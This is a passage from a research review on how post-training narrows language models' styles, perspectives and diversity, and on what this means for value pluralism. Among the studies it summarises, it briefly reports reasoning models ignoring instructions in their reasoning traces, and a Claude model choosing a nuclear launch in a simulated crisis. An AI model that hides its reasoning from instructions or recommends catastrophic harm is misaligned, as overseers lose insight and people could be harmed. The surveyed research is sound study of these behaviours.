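Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that two models and 4 to 12 items per task are too few to establish a cultural tendency. Lu and colleagues had not released their prompts, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones, with 30 to 60 items in each of four main experiments, and tested eight models in both languages. In the first experiment, models estimated how likely a situation, such as a quarrel between two people, was to improve. Changing the language moved the average estimate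 by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding a sentence about how people often grow and change moved it by 0.165.

The four experiments allow 32 comparisons between languages, one for each model in each experiment. Seven were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two, so the results don't rule out an effect of language. But the effects were mostly small and didn't follow a pattern. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, for example, Qwen shifted in the opposite direction from GPT and ERNIE.

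The new prompts may also have hidden some of the effect. For the experiment on explaining behaviour, Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages. A similar instruction had moved English answers towards the Chinese pattern in the original study. In their sample prompt, Sun and Wang also told the model not to make assumptions about cultural background, and to give a neutral rating if the scenario lacked detail. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original study, declined their critique because it neither clarified the study further nor challenged its conclusions strongly enough, according to the journal.

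Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, ran a larger test of two companies' models, GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, using text and images. They gave each model every text task 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English. The triad score was the number of relational pairings minus the number of categorical ones. The average over both models was 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, which suggests that language made no difference, but the models' separate scores are more informative.

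| Model | Prompts in Chinese | Prompts in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |

GPT-4o made relational pairings more often when prompted in Chinese, as Lu and colleagues would predict, but ERNIE made them less often. GPT-4o, the American model, also made more relational pairings than ERNIE, although psychologists associate relational pairing with East Asia. When the models explained an employee's lateness, Chinese prompts had a small effect in the expected direction, raising the average rating for collective causes from 2.93 to 3.05 on a seven-point scale.

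The image tasks were no more consistent. East Asian people tend to include more context in drawings and descriptions. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, put an average of 11.5 objects into a landscape, compared with 8.1 for Baidu's. But when the text models described pictures, OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned 8.7 objects and Baidu's ERNIE mentioned 12.3. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a lack of coherence between images and text. However, each company's drawings and descriptions came from different models, so the results don't show that any single model was inconsistent. Longer descriptions also usually mention more objects.

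Hu and colleagues' questions about feelings show how an agreeable manner can hide any other difference. When they asked ERNIE in English how often it would ideally feel various calm, pleasant emotions, it gave the maximum rating in all 100 runs. They attribute this "service persona" to RLHF, which is plausible, but they didn't test a base model. Researchers were already worried about this kind of answer in 2023, when *Assessing the nature of large language models* gave models an inventory of socially desirable responding alongside the Need for Cognition scale.

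In a triad task, a model picks which two of three words belong together. Neither pairing sounds better than the other, but word order can affect the choice. A model that tends to pair the first two words would look relational if given "seagull, sky, dog" and categorical if given "seagull, dog, sky." Researchers can cancel this effect by shuffling the words on every run.

The human results are uncertain too. The University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026) reports that a study of people at several sites did not clearly confirm the East-West difference that these tests assume. Na and colleagues also found that the tests barely correlate with one another within a group of people, so it is not surprising that models' scores conflict.

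The most consistent result, found in both 2023 and 2026, is that GPT models favour relational pairs. Yet the same assistants divide questions into parts when they answer, which looks analytic. One mundane explanation for the preference is that pretraining teaches a model which words occur together, and "train" often occurs near "tracks". Testing a base model would help check this, but these studies tested only finished assistants, so they can't show which stage of training produced the preference.

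### Post-training and human choices

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions, using a dataset called Psych-201. The dataset contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments on subjects such as gambling, memory, moral judgement and language. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions and every response.

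In one experiment, people pressed E if a compound word existed and R if it didn't. The model receives the transcript up to a response and gives a probability to each possible key. As in pretraining, its score is −log of the probability it gave to what came next, here the key the person pressed, so lower is better. The aim is to predict the person's response, even when it is wrong. In the sample transcript, the participant rejects "seaplane", which is a real word, so a model that gave the right answer would get a bad score.

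The researchers tested how well models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted participants whose data they had set aside. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was d = 0.11 for instruction tuning (training to follow requests), 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training to handle images, where d is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

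These effects are small. If the scores were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the tuned model was worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time. The consistency of the effect across model families, model sizes and kinds of training is more impressive than its magnitude.

An obvious explanation is that tuned models give too much probability to one answer. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 70% gets an average score of 0.61. One that gives A a probability of 95% gets 0.93, which is much worse, even though both models rank A first. In the terms used earlier for bullet points, this would be narrowing without a shift.

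Binz and colleagues tested this explanation by counting how often a model gave the highest probability to the option the person chose, however high that probability was. In the example, both models would match the person's choice 70% of the time. In the experiments with a fixed set of options, the tuned models matched less often than the base models, so tuning must have changed which option ranked first in some cases. Greater certainty may still explain part of the difference in scores, but it can't explain all of it.

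Some of the shift is probably a gain in ability. The differences were largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. Base models may have learned people's mental shortcuts from human text, while reasoning training rewards correct answers. In earlier work cited in the paper, humanlike biases appeared in early models and tended to disappear in newer ones. A model that stops making a common human mistake becomes less human-like, but that isn't a change of style. This explanation works less well for language experiments that have no correct answers, such as free word association.

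The gap also grew over time in instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training are making models diverge more from people. But the base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the gap could have widened even if the tuned models predicted people no better or worse than before. These figures also cover only one company's models.

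Post-training with a different aim can have the opposite effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people's choices in experiments it had not seen better than it had before this fine-tuning (d = 0.28). Adding facts about the participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality and education, made almost no difference to any model's predictions of that person's choices (effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.02).

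These results are the best evidence that post-training affects more than prose, because the models wrote no prose in these tests. They don't show that tuned models become more like one another, since two models' behaviour can become less human in different ways.

### Differences between people

People differ in what they associate with a word or count as similar, and a model could predict the average person well while missing those differences. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether preference training makes this worse. They asked models which colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". To imitate 150 people, they varied the text before the question, for example by describing a person's home town, age and job, and they asked for two answers each time.

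Each person's second answer helps to separate real differences between people from noise. Suppose half of a group always associates Monday with blue and the other half always with grey. Each person is consistent, but two people often disagree because the group holds two different ideas of Monday. If everyone instead shared one vague idea and picked blue or grey at random each time, one person's two answers would differ as often as two people's answers. The diversity score measures how much more answers vary between people than within one person, so only the first group scores highly.

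Human participants scored 15.82, and no model scored close to that. The researchers mostly compared pairs of 7-billion-parameter models that shared a base model, one with preference training and one without. The preference-trained model was usually no more diverse than its partner, although the Gemma pair was an exception when the researchers varied the randomness of the output.

Murthy and colleagues also asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the probability for models by about 0.08 on average. The models generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers pay special attention to political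 topics in preference training.

This study isolates preference training better than the one on Psych-201 because most of its pairs differed mainly in that stage. Its simulated people are less convincing, since they are all the same model with different text before the question, and unrelated or scrambled sentences increased the variety of answers more than descriptions of people did. On the similarity questions, the simulated people agreed with each other no more often than real people do, but their disagreements rarely formed distinct concepts, so a model can evidently give varied answers without representing varied points of view.

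### Honesty and kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied a choice that depends on priorities. Someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The expert would give it, say, one star out of five. The model chooses what the expert would say from four descriptions and their negations. The researchers shuffled these eight options for every question because models can favour an option for its position.

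They then fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech:

probability of a remark ∝ exp(α × total value)

A remark's total value is a weighted sum of three things: how much it informs the baker, how good it makes the baker feel, and how well it conveys the impression the speaker wants to give. A larger α means the speaker chooses the most valuable remark more reliably. The formula also gives an estimate of the intended impression, from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). People who want to be both kind and informative often call a terrible cake "not amazing", which hints at the problem but spares the baker's feelings.

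Models that reasoned before answering were blunter by default. Compared with no reasoning, a low reasoning budget shifted the impression they aimed to give by 0.23 towards informative, and a medium budget shifted it by 0.21. The weight on actually informing the baker also rose clearly for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but not for Google's. The comparison is somewhat loose because the OpenAI and Google models with reasoning were different models from the ones without it. The paper identifies Anthropic's model without reasoning as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one place and 3.5 in another.

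Murthy and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on each of two sets of preference judgements, using DPO and PPO. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Training on judgements that emphasised following instructions and telling the truth increased the weight the models gave to information, while training on judgements that emphasised harmlessness favoured kindness. But Qwen remained more focused on information than Llama, whichever set it was trained on.

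The researchers suggest that the base model and its pretraining data matter more than the preference data, as Itzhak and colleagues found for cognitive biases. But the companies that made the two models had instruction-tuned them before the experiment, so the lasting difference between the models could come from that tuning instead.

The models were also blunt only by default. When the researchers told them to make the baker feel good, they chose kinder remarks, and a small amount of reasoning strengthened the shift. Instructions to be informative had the opposite effect. The models changed much more than people did when given the same goals. People's intended impression was 0.37 when they aimed to be kind and 0.49 when they aimed to be informative, so they remained fairly tactful even with the second goal.

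## Can other styles and perspectives still be drawn out?

The models that judged the cake bluntly gave kinder answers when researchers asked for them. If assistants can generally adjust this easily, a narrow default does little harm. Someone who dislikes bulleted advice about a washing machine can ask for a plain opinion, and a vegan can ask for a recipe without eggs. But if training has removed the ability to answer differently, the assistant serves only people who already like its default.

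If post-training only shifts probability among patterns a base model already has, prompts might still draw out the less favoured ones. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by changing the prompt. However, training could also make a pattern so unlikely that no ordinary prompt draws it out.

### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss. In "default collapse", a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective. In "steerability loss", the model also becomes worse at adopting another perspective when prompted to. A model can have default collapse without steerability loss.

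To study both, the researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model to favour one side and another to favour the other. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

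They then asked each model new questions with three prompts. The default prompt mentioned no perspective. In the steering prompt, they told the model to follow a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and they counted a question as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both sides. In the recognition prompt, they gave the same principle and asked which answer expressed it. The table shows Llama's results with SFT, averaged over the twelve copies.

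| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions in its own words (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Steerability fell quickly, to 27% after 48 of about 1,400 training steps. It also fell for questions about work and family, which the training questions had not covered.

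With DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every strength of training, but steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest setting and fell below 25% at the strongest. In this experiment, at least, a developer could produce a narrow default without losing much steerability.

In the RLHF runs, the researchers also reversed some of the preference labels to simulate disagreement among raters. Under the strongest pressure, the model chose the majority's side 93% of the time with a 75–25 split, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%), and 70% of the time with a 55–45 split. These figures are rough because the RLHF models often gave less than half of their probability to the two permitted answer letters. Still, they fit the earlier calculation of how training can amplify a modest preference.

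The multiple-choice results exaggerate the loss. When the SFT models answered in their own words, an AI judge rated how strongly each answer agreed with the side the instruction requested, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement. When that was the side training had opposed, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still above neutral. A model that almost never chose the collectivist option on request could still write a fairly collectivist answer.

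Stronger pressure also did not consistently do more harm in the free-text RLHF results. The models trained with weak pressure ended up less steerable than those trained with the strongest pressure (4.31 for one weak setting, 5.38 for the strongest). Some of the loss may therefore be general damage from long training on a narrow task.

### Failure to recognise the other answer

A model that does not follow an instruction may be unable to tell which answer fits the instruction, or it may recognise the answer and still not give it. The recognition prompts help separate the two cases. On most of the questions where steering failed, the models also failed to recognise the matching answers, so refusal could explain only a small share of the failures.

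Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed Llama models only to match answers to principles. After a few updates, steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models' default answers mostly still favored the side they were originally trained on. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the other perspective hard to reach but had not erased it.

The researchers don't claim that the recognition failures caused the steering failures, and they point out that the similar wording of the two prompts could explain some of the recovery. Their figures give further reason to doubt a causal link. Before training, Llama was steerable on 88% of questions but recognised the answers on only 76%, so it could sometimes follow an instruction without passing the recognition test. In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, one-sided training reduced steerability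 from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability there, to 66%.

Dierking and colleagues deliberately used a one-sided signal and ran each configuration only once. They say the experiment isn't meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many aims and values. Ordinary post-training also includes many requests to write in different styles, which might keep models steerable.

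### Losses in released models

Released models show a milder version of the problem. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with their instruction-tuned versions. The models had to pick up an unfamiliar pattern from examples, for instance by predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in 7. On ordinary ability tests with examples in the prompt, it helped in 8 of 24 comparisons and hurt in 2.

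The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may give models strong tendencies that a few examples can't override. If so, someone who pastes in three old emails and asks for a fourth in the same voice may not get it. But the study tests learning from examples, and a model that is bad at that may still write a blunt or informal email when asked directly.

Reasoning training can also make a model respond less to a requested persona. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training filtering out styles that lower accuracy. If a model solves equations less reliably when it talks like a young child, rewarding right answers will tend to remove the childish manner.

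In their controlled comparison, reinforcement learning on mathematics slightly lowered a model's score for staying in character, from 3.19 to 3.06, while SFT lowered it to 2.53. When the researchers gave the model varied personas during the same reinforcement learning, the score rose to 3.41. The personas seem to have had little effect on mathematics performance, since average accuracy on a harder test was 47.1% with them and 46.8% without.

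### Asking for several answers at once

Users can't retrain a model, but they can change the request. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for, say, five jokes about coffee instead of one, along with its estimated probability of each. A program can then pick one of the jokes at random or according to the probabilities.

"Verbalized Sampling: How to Mitigate Mode Collapse and Unlock LLM Diversity" argues that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to whatever someone requests. If someone requests one joke, the model gives the most typical joke, but if they request several jokes with probabilities, the most typical response should be a set that resembles the range the model learned in pretraining. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text. When it was asked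 directly for one state, it kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas.

Three direct attempts at a story prompt beginning "Without a goodbye" all described a woman called Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapsed behind his turntables.

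The method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning. For poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO, it preserved about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for direct requests, which shows that much of the variety had survived post-training.

In verbalized sampling, the request for several answers may matter more than the probabilities. People rated how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4. Direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. The probabilities made more difference for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

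Zhang and colleagues also found that the basic version of verbalized sampling made the writing worse, though less so in larger models, and that versions with step-by-step reasoning or several turns avoided the drop. The problem hasn't entirely gone away in newer models. In *Creative Priming* (2026), verbalized sampling lowered an AI judge's score from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4.

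Personas are another way to get variety. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) had models write metaphors as simulated participants. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of the human pool. However, varied metaphors may not match what the people behind the personas would write. In Psych-201, personal details hardly helped models predict individuals' choices.

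### Changing the training

Dierking and colleagues also propose a training method, stance-distribution matching, that lets a developer set how often each perspective should appear. The developer chooses a dimension and a target, such as half individualist answers and half collectivist ones. During training, one AI judge decides whether a prompt involves that dimension. The model writes eight answers, and a second judge places each on a seven-point scale between the two sides. A running tally tracks how common each position has been. Each answer receives its usual reward plus a bonus:

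bonus = log(target share of its position ÷ current share of its position)

If a position should make up 25% of the answers but makes up only 5%, the bonus is 1.61. If it makes up 50%, the bonus is −0.69. Rare positions therefore become more common until they approach the target.

The researchers tried this in two small runs with a Llama 3 model. In each, a reward model favoured one side of one dimension while the bonus acted on another. The default moved towards the rewarded side as usual, from 43% to 97% in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second. On the other dimension, the divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second. The second run ended further from its target partly because many of its questions involved both dimensions, so the two aims conflicted.

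The tally covers all relevant prompts together, so a model could meet a 50–50 target by always taking the individualist side on work and the collectivist side on family. Dierking and colleagues leave the question of whether the method preserves steerability to future work. In their theory, the ideal version of the method changes only how often each perspective appears. The answers within each perspective stay as RLHF would have made them, so both sides could still come as bullet points.

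Spectrum Tuning starts from a base model and trains it on tasks that have many acceptable outputs, such as one person's survey answers or poems in a particular form. The researchers assembled more than 90 such tasks, trained the models on some and kept the rest for testing. Each training text begins with a description of the task, usually followed by several outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict every output. It has only the description when predicting the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can use the earlier ones to work out what this person or source tends to produce.

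Sorensen and colleagues asked models for 100 answers to each of 22 requests whose answers a program could check, then counted the distinct valid answers. Without examples in the prompt, the Gemma model produced 40.5 on average after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 6.2 for Google's instruction-tuned version. For Llama, the averages were 37.4 and 24.0. Spectrum-tuned models also fit the distribution of human answers at least as well as the base models did in 20 of 21 comparisons. At learning from examples, they usually only matched the base models, but they mostly avoided the damage from instruction tuning.

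However, the models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, and they often failed to follow precise requests such as "in five words". Someone who wants one reliable answer would probably prefer the ordinary assistant. The researchers consider whether the two aims conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

Other methods change preference training itself. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) splits the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model into two parts. One favours answers that are likely under the starting model, and the other favours spreading probability widely. Ordinary RLHF weights them equally, but this method lets developers set each weight separately. The three equally good jokes from earlier had base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the weight on spreading is twice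 the other weight, the best solution raises each probability to the power of one half and rescales the results to 47%, 33% and 19%. But doubling the weight on spreading also halves the influence of any difference in reward, so bad jokes become more likely too. The paper reports that quality falls less than it does under a high sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common.

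*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) also has a setting that trades variety against quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces a third method, Darling, which doesn't seem to require that tradeoff. It rewards answers for being both good and different in meaning from one another. On five benchmarks, it produced better and more novel answers than reinforcement learning for quality alone. In competition mathematics, it improved success both on a single attempt and over many attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved single-attempt success but reduced success over many attempts.

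According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), a model can settle on a few ways of reasoning even when its training data contain many. This loss of variety was much smaller when the data showed several ways to solve each problem than when they showed different ways for different problems. So a developer who wants a model to keep both algebraic and visual solutions should probably show it both for the same problem.

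*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) recovers some of the lost diversity without new training by putting some of the base model's original layers back into the post-trained model. Verbalized sampling adds to the effect.

### Asking for a different way of thinking

Most of these remedies aim to make answers more varied. Prompting for holistic or narrative reasoning is meant to change how a model reasons, but the model could respond by changing only its vocabulary. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for more diverse essay feedback and mathematics problems, overlap in wording fell by 33.6% and similarity in meaning by 28.0%. But the prompts did little to change the mix of teaching methods, such as the kinds of revision suggested or the types of mathematics task.

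Reasoning traces can be especially hard to redirect. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that many leading reasoning models appear to follow instructions in their answers but often ignore them in their traces. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was told to reason in fewer than five words and began with a twelve-word sentence about the limit. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) asked open models to begin their reasoning with a fixed sentence. Only two did so more than half the time, and some put the sentence in the answer instead. A model could therefore give an answer that sounds holistic after reasoning in its usual way.

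Switching off the reasoning trace doesn't reliably restore variety either. Karouzos and colleagues found that it mostly failed to do so in Olmo 3. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), models often still wrote out explicit reasoning with their thinking mode disabled, especially on open-ended questions.

Some requests do change more than the wording of an answer. Li and colleagues' instructions about how to structure reasoning raised strong models' scores, and telling GPT to answer as a Chinese person changed its choices on tests of holistic thinking. The language of reasoning can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model given the same English prompt about a simulated crisis chose to launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Without any instruction about reasoning, the rate was 40%, so the English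 result may be the unusual one. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning in several languages also broadened the range of values in the answers.

Asking a model to play a native speaker of a language is not equivalent to having it write in that language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice from Claude Opus 4.6 and a small Gemma 4 model under both conditions. For example, the personas' advice was more tentative and used less language about power.

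A persona can still change how a model represents words internally. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (*Persona Perspectives*, 2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B's internal representations of about 9,500 common words. They measured how far each word leaned towards "liberal" or "conservative" and towards "good" or "bad". Without a persona, the two measures were unrelated (r = 0.02). After a one-sentence instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat, words that leaned liberal also tended to lean good (r = 0.75). A conservative instruction reversed the pattern. Seven other models changed in similar ways.

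The instruction therefore altered relations between concepts before the model had written anything. But most relations stayed much the same, and asking for a political identity is different from asking for a thinking style. Researchers could test a thinking style similarly by asking a model to reason holistically and then giving it tasks that the instruction doesn't mention, such as word triads or questions about why someone was late. If only its explanations changed, the request would have affected just the wording. If its choices also changed, and changed again when researchers altered the relevant parts of the trace, the model would be using the requested style to reach its answers.

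## Does the narrowing matter for value pluralism?

Many users never ask an assistant for a different style, so its default can affect how they write and argue even if a prompt would change it. Value pluralism is the aim that AI systems serve people who reasonably hold different values. The worry that narrowing threatens this aim assumes that models favour one way of thinking, that this way of thinking carries some values or crowds others out, and that people adopt it from the models.

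Models clearly share some writing habits and ideas, but the evidence that they share a manner of thinking is mixed. A shared manner of thinking that favoured no particular values would reduce variety as it spread, but it wouldn't put anyone's values at a disadvantage. If it did favour some values but nobody adopted it, the harm would be limited to the models' own answers.

### Three forms of pluralism

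*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable. A "steerably pluralistic" model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

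Suppose 60% of a country's people want to ban fox hunting and 40% don't. An Overton pluralistic assistant would give the arguments for and against a ban in every answer. A steerable one would defend hunting if someone asked it to write as a member of the local hunt. A distributional one, asked 100 times, would support the ban in about 60 answers and oppose it in about 40.

The assistant style suits the Overton form of pluralism fairly well, since a list has room for several views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a suggestion that current training is compatible with this form because long answers typically include a few perspectives. Developers can also train for it directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to teach a single small model to present several views.

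An assistant that puts both cases in all 100 answers will produce 100 very similar answers, though, which would score as severe narrowing on a measure of output diversity. So part of the 78% loss of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found on PRISM's contested questions may have come from answers that each covered more sides. One way to check is to label every answer by the side it takes, with a separate label for answers that give both, as the grading prompt in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) does.

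Covering every side requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that deciding badly leads to false balance.

Narrowing damages distributional pluralism most directly. Sorensen and colleagues compared the distributions of models' and people's answers to international survey questions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the two distributions match.

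| Model | US, base | US, post-trained | Japan, base | Japan, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The post-trained models' answers were further from those of both countries than the base models' answers were, although the GPT-3 pair may not be the same model before and after post-training. But the American and Japanese answers were only 0.26 apart, which is closer than any base model came to the American answers. The models therefore did not represent either country accurately even before post-training.

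It's also unclear how much an ordinary user loses from the narrowing. A distributional model would give someone who asks once about fox hunting one side at random, which would hardly help them. Matching a population matters more to researchers who use models to simulate surveys, and perhaps to a society in which millions of people ask the same question.

A uniform default can leave steerable pluralism intact if the model drops the default on request, and released models have lost only some of that ability. But a model may adopt a perspective superficially. In an opinion article, Sourati and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, began by mentioning that it might not be able to see the border. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models follow an organisation's decision process as well as reach its decisions. In one domain,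 models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely they followed the process. A hospital that tested only the decisions could therefore end up with a model that weighs patients' interests quite differently from its staff, and might not notice until an unusual case came up.

### Thinking style and values in people

If analytic thinkers tend to hold different values from holistic thinkers, an analytic assistant might favour the analytic thinkers' values. Some evidence links thinking style to values. Scientific American's *Liberals Are from Mars, Conservatives Are from Venus* describes a study in which 218 people saw sets of pictures, such as a panda, a banana and a monkey. Liberals tended to pair the two animals, while conservatives tended to pair the monkey with the banana.

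Other studies use the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. *The link between intuitive thinking and social conservatism* (Yilmaz and Alper, 2019) cites a meta-analysis in which scores on this test correlated at −0.15 with social conservatism and −0.08 with economic conservatism. A correlation of −0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in social conservatism between people.

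Yilmaz and Alper then analysed data from 7,263 people in 30 societies, measuring social conservatism by the weight people gave to loyalty, authority and sanctity. In Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, each extra right answer on the three-question test was associated with a score 0.136 lower on this scale. In the other societies the estimate was 0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. (With a different statistical method, the difference between the two groups' estimates narrowly missed significance.) But Yilmaz and Saribay (2016), in *An attempt to clarify the link between cognitive style and political ideology*, found that more analytic people in Turkey were less socially conservative, so the pattern outside the West isn't settled either.

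The worry about assistants depends largely on whether a change in thinking style changes values. Several attempts to show that it does have failed. Deppe, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Reflective liberals and intuitive conservatives*, found that reflective Americans were more socially liberal, then tried to shift people's thinking with small tasks. In one, participants made phrases from sets of words that included "hunch" and "gut". The tasks repeatedly failed to make people more intuitive or reflective.

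Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017), in *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, repeated a well-known experiment in which encouraging analytic thinking had apparently weakened religious belief. In their preregistered study of 941 participants, they found a difference of 0.07 standard deviations in the opposite direction from the original result.

These failures don't show that thinking style has no effect on values, because a few minutes with a word puzzle may not change how anyone thinks. Yilmaz and Saribay (2017), in *Activating analytic thinking enhances the value given to individualizing moral foundations*, do report that analytic thinking made people give more weight to care and fairness. Still, these studies don't establish that reading analytic answers will make people more liberal or less religious.

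Thinking style may have more to do with which arguments people find convincing. In *And the Next Thing You Know*, a set of 15 studies, conservatives used slippery-slope thinking more than liberals did, partly because they relied more on intuition. *Conservatives and liberals tend to engage in different evidence-gathering strategies* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which liberals and more reflective people tended to look for comprehensive statistics, while conservatives and more intuitive people focused on single data points. An assistant that always argues from statistics might therefore suit some people's idea of good evidence better than others', even if it never recommends a policy.

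The human link between cognitive style and politics may not hold for models. In the triad tests, GPT models favoured relational pairs, as American conservatives do, but Stray and colleagues found that GPT's default political answers leaned liberal.

### Moral judgement in models

Researchers can test the link in models more directly by changing how a model reasons and checking whether its moral verdicts change. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios with their thinking mode on and off. Turning it on changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. It more often changed the ethical theory the models named as their reason, in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

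Much of this could be noise. When Madur ran the same prompt three times, the verdict varied in up to 7 scenarios per setting, and the named theory varied in 4 to 22. Claude also wrote only 33 tokens of reasoning on average, so its thinking mode had little chance to change anything.

Over all the scenarios, thinking hardly changed how much the models agreed. Agreement was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose more on the 21 scenarios that Madur picked out because the models had disagreed about them without thinking. There, the average number of pairs of models that agreed went from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But some of the original disagreement was likely due to chance, so agreement on these scenarios would probably have risen in a second run even without thinking.

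Models may still share particular values. *CORDA* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it tested put avoiding direct harm ahead of minimising total harm unless told otherwise, and some kept failing to apply a different order of priorities even when explicitly told to. That default is a substantive moral position, which a utilitarian would reject. *CORDA* suggests that ordinary safety training already makes models comply with rules against direct harm. If so, the value probably came from that training and not from the style, since a bulleted, carefully qualified answer could just as easily recommend the opposite.

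The two studies' results also differ somewhat on the default. In Madur's scenarios, Gemini labeled its reasoning utilitarian about 59% of the time, though a model's label for its reasoning may not match its choices.

Post-training can give models both a style and some moral defaults, but there is little evidence that the style produces the defaults. It is more plausible that the style crowds out certain kinds of argument, and the best evidence for this comes from changes in people's essays.

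### Essays written with an assistant

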